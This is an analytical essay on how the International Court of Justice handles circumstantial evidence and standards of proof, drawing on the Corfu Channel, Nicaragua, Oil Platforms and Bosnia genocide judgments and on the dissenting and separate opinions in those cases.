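Albania's conduct after the discovery of the minefield was also odd. On 13 November its government telegraphed the United Nations to protest against the British sweep, without mentioning the mines. It protested again on 27 November but still did not complain about the minelaying, which would have been a far more serious violation of its sovereignty if it had not consented. Albania did not notify shipping of the mines or open an investigation, whereas Greece had immediately set up a commission of inquiry into the explosions. The Court thought this conduct made sense if Albania knew of the minelaying and wanted the circumstances to stay secret.

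The evidence about visibility was more technical. The mines lay in two rows, and the nearest was 500 metres from the shore. According to the naval experts' reports, which the International Court of Justice annexed to its judgment, the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in the watched area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast between Denta Point and St George's Monastery. They also needed reasonably good visibility, because they had to take bearings from landmarks on the coast.

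The first report left doubts about what anyone could see or hear at night, so the Court sent two of the experts to Saranda. On 28 January 1949 they ran a test in conditions that favoured a clandestine operation. There was no moon, and the motor ship they used was only 27 metres long, had no bridge or funnel, and showed no lights. One expert travelled on the ship along the line of the eastern row of mines while the other watched from the monastery. The watchers heard the engine at 1,800 metres and glimpsed the ship at 670 metres before trees hid it. They saw it again at about 800 metres and kept it in sight until it was about 1,900 metres away.

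Albanian officials told the experts that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night and watched the sea only by day. That same evening, two soldiers with rifles stopped the party on its way up the hill.

The experts considered it indisputable that if coastguards kept a normal look-out with binoculars at Cape Kiephali, Denta Point and the monastery, in normal weather, they must have noticed the minelaying. The Court found no proof of a look-out at Denta Point in 1946, so it relied on the other two posts, which Albania had admitted were there, and concluded that coastguards at one or both would have seen the ships.

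The experts' detailed answers show that this was not entirely reliable. After three judges sent further questions, the experts compared what would be visible from each post if the ships came from and returned to the north with what would be visible if they came from and returned to the south.

| Ships came from and returned to | Laid the mines starting from | Cape Kiephali | St George's Monastery | Denta Point |
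|---|---|---|---|---|
| The north | The north | Would see | Might not see | Must see |
| The north | The south | Would see | Would see | Must see |
| The south | The north | Would not see | Might not see | Must see |
| The south | The south | Would not see | Must see | Must see |

If the ships came from the south and laid the mines starting from the north, Denta Point was the only post that was certain to see them, and nobody had proved that anyone was there. This scenario was plausible. The experts thought that ships from the north would most likely start laying at the southern end, to avoid crossing their own mines on the way home, and by the same logic ships from the south would start at the northern end. Britain argued that the minelayers came from Yugoslavia, to the north, but the Court had rejected that theory for lack of proof, so it could hardly assume here that the ships came from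 the north.

The gap is narrow. Ships from the south would still have had to pass near the monastery, and the guards there might have heard them, as the experts heard the much smaller test ship. But the Court did not discuss the gap, and held categorically that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

If Albania knew of the mines, it had a duty to warn shipping, and its own counsel accepted that it would be responsible if it had known in time. The Court considered the assumption most favourable to Albania, that the mines were laid on the last possible night, 21 to 22 October. A general notice to all shipping might then have been impossible. But the monastery look-out had reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion, and nobody tried to warn the ships. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes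 to five.

### The dissenters' case

The most careful dissent came from the Egyptian judge, although several other dissenters came from communist states, which might suggest that they voted with Albania's allies. Badawi Pasha (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, agreed that there was a strong suspicion that Albania had known, but argued that this suspicion did not amount to proof.

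Badawi Pasha's main complaint was that the majority had used the same evidence twice. He counted seven indications that Britain had put forward to prove collusion, including Albania's strange conduct and the risk that look-outs would see the minelayers. The Court found that these did not prove collusion, but then relied on some of them to prove knowledge. He thought that arguments too weak to establish collusion could not be accepted as proof of knowledge, which Britain had argued was a consequence of collusion.

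A court can consistently find that Albania knew of the minelaying while rejecting, on the same facts, the claim that it colluded. If Albania colluded, it knew, so knowledge is at least as likely as collusion and may be much more likely. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Albania colluded, a 36 per cent chance that its look-outs merely saw the ships, and a 4 per cent chance that it was ignorant. Neither collusion nor an accidental sighting is proved to a high standard, but the probability that Albania knew is 96 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since the judges gave none and no one could derive them from the evidence.

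Badawi Pasha's narrower argument still holds. He wrote that, if collusion is set aside, a finding of knowledge requires that somebody on the coast actually saw the minelaying, so it depends entirely on the visibility evidence. The experts had established what guards would see under certain conditions, but not that those conditions existed. Nobody knew what the weather was like or the date of the minelaying, which could have been any day between 15 May and 22 October. Badawi Pasha added that October weather in the area is often abnormal, and that no one had shown that the look-outs kept watch all night.

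Judge Zoričić, from Yugoslavia, also argued in a declaration attached to the judgment that even if the guards at the monastery or Cape Kiephali saw ships passing, they might not have realised that the ships were laying mines. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, and Cape Kiephali was several kilometres away. Krylov similarly noted that the experts in the night test knew when the boat had left and first saw it at 670 to 800 metres. He did not mention that they had followed it to 1,900 metres, although following a ship is easier than spotting it.

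The dissenters argued that Albania's behaviour could be innocent, because its government was new and had no experience of diplomacy. Badawi Pasha observed that innocent people sometimes look guilty under accusation, and that a state's conduct is even harder to interpret because it may result from compromise between officials or from foreign advice. Ečer thought that whoever laid the mines had also wanted to harm Albania, and so would have had strong reason to hide from its guards.

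These objections weaken each part of the evidence, but the majority relied on the parts in combination. Bad weather might explain why the look-outs missed the ships, but not why Albania protested twice to the United Nations without complaining about the mines. Inexperience might explain the telegrams, but it would not make it easier to lay mines undetected for two hours beside a guarded coast. Albania could have been ignorant only if the guards failed and the government then happened to behave as though it had something to hide. That is unlikely, but whether it is unlikely enough to leave no reasonable doubt is a closer question than the judgment suggests, given the unknown date and weather and the gap in the experts' coverage.

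Krylov would have gone further and excluded indirect evidence altogether. He doubted that it could ever make one state responsible to another, and wrote that "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". If courts followed him, a state could avoid responsibility for almost anything on its own territory by keeping witnesses out. His objection would also apply to direct testimony, which gives only a probability because witnesses lie and make mistakes.

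### When arms crossed Nicaragua

The limits of the inference became clearer in the 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's claim against the United States over American support for the contra rebels. The United States had justified its actions as collective self-defence, saying it was helping El Salvador resist a rebellion that Nicaragua was arming. The judges examined this defence even though the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings.

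The judges inferred from consistent indications, several of which came from Nicaragua itself, that arms had passed intermittently through Nicaraguan territory to the Salvadoran rebels between July 1979 and the early months of 1981. The evidence for later shipments was very weak, even though the United States was using extensive resources to watch for them by land, sea and air. The judges thought that a large and persistent flow would probably have come to light.

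The Court then asked whether the Nicaraguan government was responsible for the arms that did cross, and quoted the 1949 passage on control of territory. Nicaragua did not deny that weapons might be passing through its territory, but it denied that this was official policy. The Court declined to infer that it was, for either period.

The Court compared Nicaragua's position with that of its neighbours. Nicaragua and El Salvador have no common border, so the arms had to cross the Gulf of Fonseca or go through Honduras. Nobody suspected Honduras of helping the Salvadoran rebels, yet some of the arms allegedly crossed its territory, and El Salvador could not keep them out either. The Court reasoned that if these governments could not stop the smuggling even with American help, it would be unreasonable to conclude that Nicaragua must be permitting it. The Court thought a limited traffic of this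 kind could realistically go on without the territorial government knowing.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could point to a particular operation at a known place, lasting at least two hours, within view of posts that Albania admitted it had manned. Experts went there and tested what the guards could see. In the Nicaragua case, nobody tied the arms in Nicaragua to a particular convoy that passed a particular checkpoint, so there was nothing comparable to test. The argument that Nicaragua knew about the arms therefore rested mainly on its control of its territory, which the Court had said in 1949 was not enough to prove knowledge.

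Nicaragua also had a much stronger innocent explanation. Smugglers regularly cross borders without government help, and Honduras was an example from the same region and trade. Albania could give no example of a foreign navy laying a minefield unnoticed beside a guarded coast. Krylov said there had been many secret minelaying operations in naval history, but that was too general to explain the one off Albania.

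The evidence of conduct also differed. In talks with an American diplomat in August 1981, the Nicaraguan leader Daniel Ortega said that his government had acted against the traffic when it received precise information, but could not do so without it. A government might say this to cover up its involvement, but the United States could have checked the explanation. Albania had given no similar explanation about the mines.

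The finding on the earlier period is less secure than the one on the later period. David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst who testified for Nicaragua, accepted under questioning by Judge Stephen Schwebel that the Nicaraguan government had been involved in supplying arms in late 1980 and early 1981. Schwebel relied heavily on this in his dissent. The majority could treat it as an analyst's opinion rather than something he had seen, but the Court usually takes a concession by a party's own witness seriously.

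The comparison is limited in one respect, because the two states had to prove different things. Britain needed to show only that Albania knew of the mines, since that knowledge created the duty to warn. To support its plea of self-defence, the United States needed to show that Nicaragua was responsible for supplying the arms, and knowledge of the smuggling alone would not have been enough.

### Easier means of proof and lower standards

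In *Corfu Channel*, the Court gave the victim more freedom in the *means* of proof, the kinds of evidence from which it may build its case, when the respondent controls the territory. In the same passage, it set the *standard* of proof at no room for reasonable doubt, which is about as high as a standard can be. Lawyers sometimes cite the case as if territorial control also lowered the standard, but the Court did not say that.

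In the customs post example from earlier, State A cannot get the duty roster because B holds it. Under the 1949 rule, the judges should not reject A's claim merely because it lacks the roster, and should be willing to reason from the trucks and the boot prints. If the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, A still loses as long as smugglers remain a serious possibility. If the standard were lowered to the balance of probabilities, A could win without ruling out smugglers.

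In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court treated the passage of arms through Nicaragua and the government's responsibility for it as separate questions. It inferred from indirect evidence that arms had crossed the country, though it admitted that it lacked full proof of the details. It could also have relied on indirect evidence to establish the government's responsibility, but found that there was not enough of it.

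*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, was sceptical of the distinction. It noted that Britain could prove Albania's knowledge with inferences that would not have been adequate to prove Albania or Yugoslavia complicit, and argued that this in practice shifted the burden of proof.

This is wrong about the rule, because Albania would have won if the evidence had been evenly balanced, and knowledge was easier to prove than complicity because it was a smaller claim. But it has some force as a description of what can happen in a courtroom. The ICJ already admits almost any evidence, so permission to use circumstantial evidence adds little unless the judges also become more willing to draw conclusions from it. A judge who sympathises with a victim shut out of the territory may then overlook a gap that would otherwise have counted as a reasonable doubt. The majority may have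 done this when it passed over the one route on which neither of the look-out posts Albania admitted to was sure to see the ships.

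## When suggestive evidence was not enough

In 1949 the Court could hold Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines. But when Iran sued the United States over attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the judges had to ask which state had attacked American ships. This was difficult because Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf.

From 1984 Iran and Iraq both attacked neutral countries' tankers in what became known as the Tanker War. Rigaux (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Rigaux (translation)*, cited figures of 234 ships attacked by Iraq and 163 by Iran. In the deadliest attack, in May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American warship USS *Stark*, killing 36 people by his count. Iraq later paid compensation. The United States then put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag and escorted them with its navy.

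The American navy attacked Iranian oil platforms twice. It struck the Reshadat complex on 19 October 1987, three days after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City*, and the Salman and Nasr complexes on 18 April 1988, four days after the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine.

### Why the United States had to prove that Iran attacked it

Iran brought its case in 1992 under a 1955 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries' territories. Iran did not have to prove that the United States had attacked the platforms, because the United States admitted it. It argued that the treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a state's essential security interests, and that the attacks were in any case self-defence. The Court interpreted the treaty in light of the general international law on the use of force, so the first argument could succeed only if the attacks qualified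 as self-defence.

A state that pleads self-defence is asserting that somebody attacked it. Under the ordinary rule it must prove this, even if it is the respondent. The United States therefore had to show that:

- Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States;
- those attacks were grave enough to be "armed attacks", the term in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter;
- the American response was necessary and proportionate;
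- the platforms were legitimate military targets.

Iranian attacks on other countries' ships could not make up for what was missing from this proof. A state may use force to defend another only if the victim asks for help, and the United States did not claim to have acted on that basis.

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, but it did not have to prove this. The ICJ said that it need not attribute the missile to either state "on the basis of a balance of evidence". The American defence failed if the evidence was insufficient to show that Iran had fired it. This may mean only that the judges did not have to name a culprit, or it may also mean that the United States would lose even if Iran was more likely than Iraq to have fired the missile.

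In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the ICJ found by fourteen votes to two that the American attacks on the platforms were not justified. *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms* (Bekker, 2003) explains that Iran's claim still failed because the attacks had not affected commerce between the two territories. The Reshadat platforms were under repair in October 1987, and by April 1988 an American embargo had stopped direct trade in crude oil. Several judges thought the Court should therefore not have ruled on self-defence.

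### The missile that hit the Sea Isle City

The *Sea Isle City*, one of the reflagged Kuwaiti tankers, was near a Kuwaiti oil terminal when the missile struck, injuring six crew members. The United States said that the missile was a Silkworm, a Chinese-made cruise missile, and that Iran had fired it from the Fao area. Iran had occupied much of this Iraqi peninsula since February 1986 and had captured three missile sites there. The United States also alleged that there was a fourth site nearby, in Iran. Iran replied that the fighting had put the captured sites out of action and that the fourth did not exist.

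The United States had to show what kind of missile it was, where it was launched, and that Iran could have launched it from there.

The United States submitted satellite and aerial images of the four alleged sites, with an expert's analysis. Iran's experts said the installations looked nothing like a normal Silkworm site. The judges found the images too unclear to establish that Iran had missile-firing equipment in the area. Even a clear picture of a launcher would have shown only that Iran could have fired the missile.

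The United States had no fragments of the missile that hit the tanker in October 1987. It relied on an expert's statement about fragments from similar attacks early that year, which American military analysts had examined. Those fragments could show what missiles were used in the earlier attacks, but not what missile hit the tanker. The Court called evidence of this kind "suggestive, but no more".

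The type of missile mattered because it affected where the missile could have been launched from. The United States said a Silkworm had a range of about 105 km and flew straight until it neared its target. Iran said the missile could follow a curved path and that Iraq had modified versions with a range of up to 150 or 200 km. The judges did not choose between the experts. Different models existed, and there was no direct evidence of which type had hit the ship.

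In statements given in May 1997, two Kuwaiti officers said that soldiers on Kuwaiti islands had seen six missiles launched from Iranian-held territory during 1987. One officer said that he had himself seen the missile of 16 October pass overhead, and gave its approximate bearing. But he was speaking ten years later, and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. He had signed the statement in both English and Arabic, and the Arabic text did not mention the bearing. The discrepancy was serious because the bearing was the evidence that this missile had come from the direction of Fao.

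Three months before the attack, Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, announced that Iran would attack the United States if it did not "leave the region". The Court held that this did not prove Iran had carried out any particular later attack. The United States also cited Lloyd's Maritime Information Service, Jane's Intelligence Review and other publications that blamed Iran. The Court did not know what these publications had relied on, and repeated its 1986 warning that many reports may come from one source.

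Iran argued instead that Iraq had fired the missile from an aircraft, a ship or its own part of the Fao peninsula. The United States answered that its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf at the time, and that its satellite images showed no Iraqi launch site in the area. The judgment records these answers but does not assess them. This is a weakness in its reasoning, since evidence against an Iraqi launch also supported the claim that Iran was responsible. Even so, this evidence would probably not have been enough to prove the American case, because the radar evidence could not exclude a launch from land, and images too unclear to identify an Iranian launcher were weak evidence that Iraq had none.

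Iran and Iraq also both had a motive. Iran had a reason to attack Kuwait's oil trade because Kuwait was helping to finance Iraq's war. According to Iran, Iraq wanted to draw other countries into the war. Rigaux thought that the sole purpose of the attack on the *Stark* might have been to make Iran look responsible. This was speculation, but it makes Iran's theory about the *Sea Isle City* harder to dismiss.

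The Court added that the incident would not have been an armed attack on the United States even if Iran had been responsible. A missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at that particular ship. The Court reached the same conclusion when it considered the missile together with the other incidents from 1987 that the United States cited.

### The mine that hit the Samuel B. Roberts

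The evidence about the mine was stronger. The *Samuel B. Roberts* was returning to Bahrain after escorting a convoy when it hit the mine in international waters. Ten sailors were injured, and the ship was badly damaged but did not sink. Over the next few days, Belgian, Dutch and American mine-clearing forces found several moored mines nearby that bore Iranian serial numbers.

These serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including some that American forces had found on the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel they boarded in 1987. The United States said it had caught the ship laying mines. Iran admitted that the ship was carrying mines but said it was only transporting them. It also denied any systematic minelaying in the Gulf and suggested that Iraq might have laid the mine that hit the frigate.

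The Court dealt with all of this in one paragraph. Both sides were laying mines, so other Iranian minelaying did not show that Iran had laid this one. The Court called the serial-number evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", without saying what was missing.

One gap in the evidence was that nobody could read a serial number on the mine that had exploded. To attribute that mine to Iran on the basis of the neighbouring mines, the judges would have had to infer that it belonged to the same group and that Iran's own forces had laid the group. Iraq might have laid a separate mine in the area or used mines captured from Iran, but the judgment cites no evidence for either possibility.

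*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* considers Iran's responsibility proved "beyond any reasonable doubt". It notes that the mines had no marine growth on them, so they had been laid recently. *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* finds it "undeniable" that Iran laid mines to sink and damage ships. It cites the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*, which struck a mine in August 1987. Iran helped to clear the area and destroyed several mines, but none of the reports indicated that Iran had identified them.

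Kooijmans seems right about the frigate. The serial numbers were much better evidence than the type of missile. Suppose a judge initially thinks Iran and Iraq equally likely to be responsible for an attack. If both had Silkworms and were equally likely to use them, proof that the missile was a Silkworm would leave the odds at 1 to 1. But if mines with Iranian serial numbers were 20 times as likely to be found nearby after an Iranian operation as after an Iraqi one, finding them would raise the odds that Iran was responsible to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but the serial numbers clearly pointed to Iran much more strongly than to Iraq.

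### Why Albania's knowledge was easier to infer

Both cases concerned explosions at sea and a government that denied involvement, but the inferences were different.

| | Corfu Channel | *Sea Isle City* | *Samuel B. Roberts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to be inferred | Albania knew of the minelaying | Iran fired the missile | Iran laid the mine |
| Main alternative | Albania's guards noticed nothing | Iraq fired it | Iraq laid it |
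| Control of the area | Albania controlled the coast and its waters | Kuwait controlled the waters where the ship was; Iran held much of the alleged launch area | No state had exclusive control |
| Result | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The most important difference is what the Court had to infer. It could find that Albania knew about the mines without identifying who laid them, but in the Gulf it had to determine who the attacker was.

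The closer comparison is with Britain's failed claim that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines. The American evidence was much stronger than Britain's, because there were serial numbers to compare and Iran admitted that the *Iran Ajr* had been carrying mines.

Control of the area also mattered. *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* quotes the 1949 passage on a victim's freedom to use indirect evidence, but acknowledges that the passage rested on Albania's exclusive control of its territory, whereas the attacks on American ships allegedly happened in international waters.

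That is true of the frigate but not of the tanker, which was in Kuwaiti waters. If the United States was right about the launch site, Iran held the place where investigators would have had to look for evidence. The reason for the 1949 rule therefore applied at least partly to the missile. Still, more freedom to use indirect evidence would not have made the images clearer or the officer's account more reliable.

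### The standard that the Court did not name

Whether the evidence about the mine was enough may have depended on the standard of proof. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had explained who bore the burden of proof but not what standard they had to meet. The Court called the evidence "insufficient" without saying what would have been sufficient. She also found it unclear whether the judges had rejected indirect evidence about the missile altogether or had accepted it and found it too weak.

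Higgins thought that the evidence on the mine was "on any test rather weighty" and had none of the technical uncertainty that surrounded the missile. Yet the Court discussed the missile over 15 paragraphs and the mine in one. She similarly criticized the Court's treatment of the American evidence that Iran used the platforms for military operations. Some of that evidence was direct and some indirect, and its sources ranged from neutral to partisan, but the Court did not try to sort it and said only that it was "not sufficiently convinced".

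Higgins objected to the Court's method but did not say that its factual conclusions were wrong. Her objection is hard to answer, because a losing party cannot tell whether it needed slightly better evidence or evidence of a different kind.

In his separate opinion, Buergenthal (2003) asked whether the evidence had to be "convincing", "preponderant", "overwhelming" or "beyond a reasonable doubt". He noted that the Court had asked for "sufficient" evidence about the missile but "conclusive" evidence about the mine, without explaining the change. The wording of the judgment supports him, although as the American judge he might have been expected to sympathise with the United States.

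He also criticised the Court for judging each item about the missile separately. Khamenei's threat did not prove that Iran fired this missile, but it was evidence of Iranian policy. Because mariners in the Gulf trusted the publications that blamed Iran, he thought the Court could at least have required Iran to show that those publications were unreliable. Taken together, the evidence might have shown that the United States had reasonable grounds to blame Iran.

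This criticism has some merit, since in 1949 the Court had given special weight to linked facts. But combining evidence helps less when every item leaves the same question unanswered. The threat, the earlier fragments and the earlier launches all made an Iranian attack more plausible, but none of them showed where the missile of 16 October had come from.

Buergenthal read the treaty as requiring the Court to ask whether the United States had convincing reasons at the time for thinking its measures necessary, whereas the majority asked whether Iran had in fact attacked. A government can reasonably blame the wrong state, so the choice between these questions could decide a case even if everyone agreed on the standard of proof.

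### Unequal access to the evidence

Owada was more concerned with the parties' unequal positions. Iran did not have to prove the attacks on its platforms, because they were public knowledge. The United States had to prove attacks that Iran denied, in a war where Iraq might equally have been responsible. If it failed, it would lose its own claim against Iran and could also be held responsible for attacking the platforms.

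Judge Owada called Iraq a "hidden third party". Iraq was probably involved in the events but took no part in the case, so the judges heard nothing from one of the two suspects. Owada agreed that the United States had not met its burden of proof, and he did not propose shifting that burden to Iran. But he wanted the Court to use its own powers to investigate the facts more thoroughly.

The Court could usefully have appointed its own experts, as it had in 1949, to study the missile's range and the satellite images. They might not have learned much about the launch 16 years later, but they would have given the judges a neutral opinion on technical points where the parties' experts contradicted each other.

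Rigaux saw the inequality differently. The American attacks were proved and deliberate, whereas the Iranian ones were not proved to the Court's satisfaction. On this view, the United States naturally had more to prove, because it was trying to justify force it admitted using.

### The danger of using force on a probability

Kooijmans gave the best reason for the Court's caution when he wrote that, because the law restricts force so strictly, "probabilities or even near certainties do not suffice as justification". If a court wrongly orders a state to pay compensation, the money can be returned, but a state that bombs the wrong country may kill people who had nothing to do with the original attack and may start a war.

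If states could use force whenever another state was more likely than not to be responsible for an attack, they could lawfully act on evidence that left almost a 50 per cent chance of error. The risk is greater when a third state would benefit from the mistake. Iraq would have gained from an American attack on Iran, and a low standard would give a state in that position a reason to stage an incident so that its enemy would be blamed.

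A high standard of proof also has the drawback of protecting states that attack covertly in places where someone else could have been responsible. Kooijmans answered that the United States had other ways to protect its shipping. Other countries had relied on diplomatic protests and a military presence in the Gulf. If force was necessary, he suggested acting against naval vessels known to be laying mines, which would have been much more closely connected to the threat than an oil platform.

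His opinion also shows that the outcome did not depend on the disputed finding about the mine. He thought Iran had laid it, but he still considered the attacks on the Salman and Nasr platforms unjustified because nothing indicated that the platforms had played a role in the mining.

The majority had similar doubts about necessity. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. In October 1987 its forces had also attacked one platform that was not in the original plan, as a "target of opportunity". The April attacks were part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, and the Court considered that operation disproportionate to the damage to one warship.

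These points support the result, but they do not explain why the Court did not state its standard of proof. It could have openly required very strong evidence before a state uses force.

### Later proposals

Simma had a different solution to the problem of two possible culprits. The Court rejected the United States' counter-claim that Iran had made the Gulf dangerous for commerce. Simma would have accepted the counter-claim in its general form, because Iran was responsible for a significant part of the danger even if nobody could say exactly how much. According to SHARES (2012), he relied on joint and several responsibility, under which each wrongdoer can be liable for all of a shared harm, and did not think Iraq had to be a party to the case.

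He drew partly on *Summers v. Tice*, an American case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third. The injured man could not prove whose shot hit him, and the court held both shooters liable. Opinio Juris' *General Principles of International Law for Apportioning Responsibility* (2010) criticised his survey of American law for overlooking a more recent authority, which found no majority rule on how to divide liability when several people cause one indivisible harm.

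Even if Simma was right about compensation, which a court can divide between two wrongdoers, his reasoning would not help a state that pleads self-defence. Proof that either Iran or Iraq had attacked would not have entitled the United States to bomb whichever it chose.

In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, Green accepted that the standard of proof may reasonably vary between types of dispute. But he argued that every claim of self-defence should face the same standard, preferably one the Court states openly. In his reading, an implicit standard had begun to emerge from the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms judgments. The Court then applied it in some passages of its 2005 judgment on the war in the Congo and contradicted it in others.

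The case for a stated standard is especially strong here because governments must decide whether to use force long before any court examines their evidence. The United States acted within days of each incident, and the judgment came more than 15 years later. A clear standard would have given the United States a reason to take the Kuwaiti officer's statement, including the bearing, in 1987 instead of 1997, although it would not have produced the missing missile fragments.

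## Why graver charges need stronger proof

In 2003, Higgins complained that nobody could tell what standard of proof the International Court of Justice was applying. She was the Court's President by 26 February 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide claim in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. In that judgment, the Court stated what level of proof it required.

### The standards in the Bosnian case

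Bosnia argued that it was accusing Serbia of breaking a treaty, not prosecuting it for a crime, so the balance of probabilities should be enough. Serbia replied, using the language of the Corfu Channel judgment, that the evidence for a charge this grave should leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The Court came close to Serbia's position without adopting its words. In paragraphs 209 and 210, it set these requirements:

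- **Genocide and related acts.** The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and the judges must be "fully convinced". This also covers the other acts that Article III of the Genocide Convention lists: conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity.
- **Attribution.** The same standard applies to proof that those acts were the acts of the accused state.
- **Failure to prevent or punish genocide.** The Court requires "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

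In its 2007 judgment, the Court said it had "long recognized" the rule about fully conclusive evidence, and cited its 1949 judgment. This slightly overstates the earlier ruling, in which the Court required more certainty for a charge of exceptional gravity but did not specify how much more. In 2007 the Court named the standard but still did not explain how it compared with the standards that national courts use.

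The Court applies the same standard to attribution, so an applicant can prove a massacre and still lose if it is unclear whom the killers were working for.

The wording on prevention and punishment is harder to interpret. The Court presumably meant something less than full conviction, since otherwise it had no reason to treat these duties separately. But an allegation of failing to prevent genocide is itself very serious, so the level of certainty "appropriate" to it could be nearly as high.

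### What the Court found about Srebrenica

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The ICJ relied heavily on the Yugoslavia tribunal's findings and concluded that this was genocide. It accepted that mass killings had taken place elsewhere in Bosnia, but was not convinced that the killers there had intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group.

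The Court then had to decide what part Serbia had played. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serbs throughout the war and paid the salaries of some of their officers. The judges did not think this made the officers Serbian officials, because the Bosnian Serb president appointed them to their commands and they answered to the Bosnian Serb leadership. Their army was also not dependent enough on Serbia for the Court to treat it as Serbia's own, since the two leaderships had disagreed about strategy.

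Bosnia could still have won by proving that the killers acted on Serbia's instructions or under its "effective control". It had to prove this for the operation in which the killings took place, not just for the war in general. The Yugoslavia tribunal had used a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group, but the ICJ thought this stretched a state's responsibility too far. The ICJ did not have the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, because Serbia had blacked out parts of them. The evidence it did have indicated that Bosnian Serb commanders decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

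The claim of complicity came closer to succeeding. The judges had little doubt that the killers had used resources from Serbian aid. But an accomplice must at least know that the people it is helping intend to commit genocide. The commanders had decided on the killings shortly before they began, and carried most of them out between 13 and 16 July. The Court found no conclusive proof that Belgrade knew of the decision at that point and went on supplying aid. Four judges disagreed. One of them, Kenneth Keith, thought the evidence proved that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had known.

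Bosnia won its claim that Serbia had breached the duty to prevent genocide. The Court said that this duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then do what it reasonably can, which depends largely on its influence over the people likely to commit it. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state. Its leaders knew how much hatred there was around Srebrenica, and the Court had already ordered Serbia in 1993 to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. The judges concluded that the authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the enclave. They also found that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to prevent the killings.

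The judges also discussed a conversation the American general Wesley Clark described to the Yugoslavia tribunal. Clark said he had asked Milošević how he could have let General Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, kill all those people. According to Clark, Milošević answered that he had warned Mladić not to do it, but Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying this. If he did say it, the remark leaves unclear how much he knew in advance, but it is strong evidence that he saw the danger.

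Serbia also lost on the claim that it had failed to punish genocide. There was plenty of mutually corroborating information that Mladić, whom the tribunal had indicted for genocide, had spent long periods in Serbia without the authorities arresting him. Serbian police arrested him in a village there in 2011.

| Claim against Serbia | What Bosnia had to prove about Serbia's role | Standard | Result |
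|---|---|---|---|
| It committed genocide | The killers were part of the Serbian state, or acted on its instructions or under its effective control | Fully conclusive evidence | Not proved (13 votes to 2) |
| It was complicit | It gave aid knowing that the killers intended genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Not proved (11 to 4) |
| It failed to prevent genocide | It knew or should have known of a serious risk, and did not use its influence | High level of certainty | Proved (12 to 3) |
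| It failed to punish genocide | It did not arrest Mladić and hand him over | High level of certainty | Proved (14 to 1) |

### How the choice of obligation changed the result

In *The Bosnia Genocide Case*, Amerasinghe (2008) considers the judgment a significant contribution to the law of evidence, particularly on the standard and methods of proof. But Bosnia won on prevention mostly because it had less to prove, and the difference between the two standards probably explains only a small part of the result.

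A finding of complicity depended on what Belgrade knew during a few days in July, while a finding of failure to prevent required only that Belgrade should have seen a serious danger. A judge could think it only likely that Milošević knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, yet be certain that he knew a massacre was a real possibility. The prevention claim would therefore probably have succeeded even if the Court had required fully conclusive evidence. Britain had benefited from the same difference in 1949, when it could prove that Albania knew about the mines but not that it had colluded in laying them.

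In the customs post example, A loses under a high standard because smugglers might have started the fire. Suppose instead that a treaty obliged B to do what it could to stop anyone attacking the post from its territory. A would no longer need to prove that the attackers were soldiers rather than smugglers. It could point to earlier threats, a police force that ignored them, and tracks leading back across the border.

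A claim that a state failed to prevent genocide still requires fully conclusive evidence that genocide occurred, because the Court held that a state breaches this duty only if somebody commits genocide. Croatia's claims about prevention and punishment failed in 2015 because it had not proved that genocide had occurred.

Bosnia also gained less from the claim that was easier to prove. The judges refused to award compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because they could not conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. It is hard to see how Bosnia could have proved this, since it would have had to show what Mladić would have done under pressure that Serbia never applied. The judges treated their declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention as sufficient redress.

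The judges' votes in the 2026 judgment on Myanmar also varied by obligation. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they divided nine to six on whether Myanmar had committed genocide, but eleven to four on whether it had failed to punish those responsible. At least two judges must therefore have thought that genocide was not proved against Myanmar but that it had still broken its duty to punish. The Court also found, by fourteen votes to one, that Myanmar had not enacted the laws the Convention requires. That claim requires no inference about intent, since the judges can read the country's statutes.

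### Lower thresholds for other claims and other stages

The Court has asked for less certainty when the charge was less grave. In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), a case under treaties against racial discrimination and the financing of terrorism, it looked for "convincing" evidence. Most of Ukraine's claims still failed. For example, the judges were not convinced that the victims of disappearances and killings in Crimea were attacked because of their ethnic origin.

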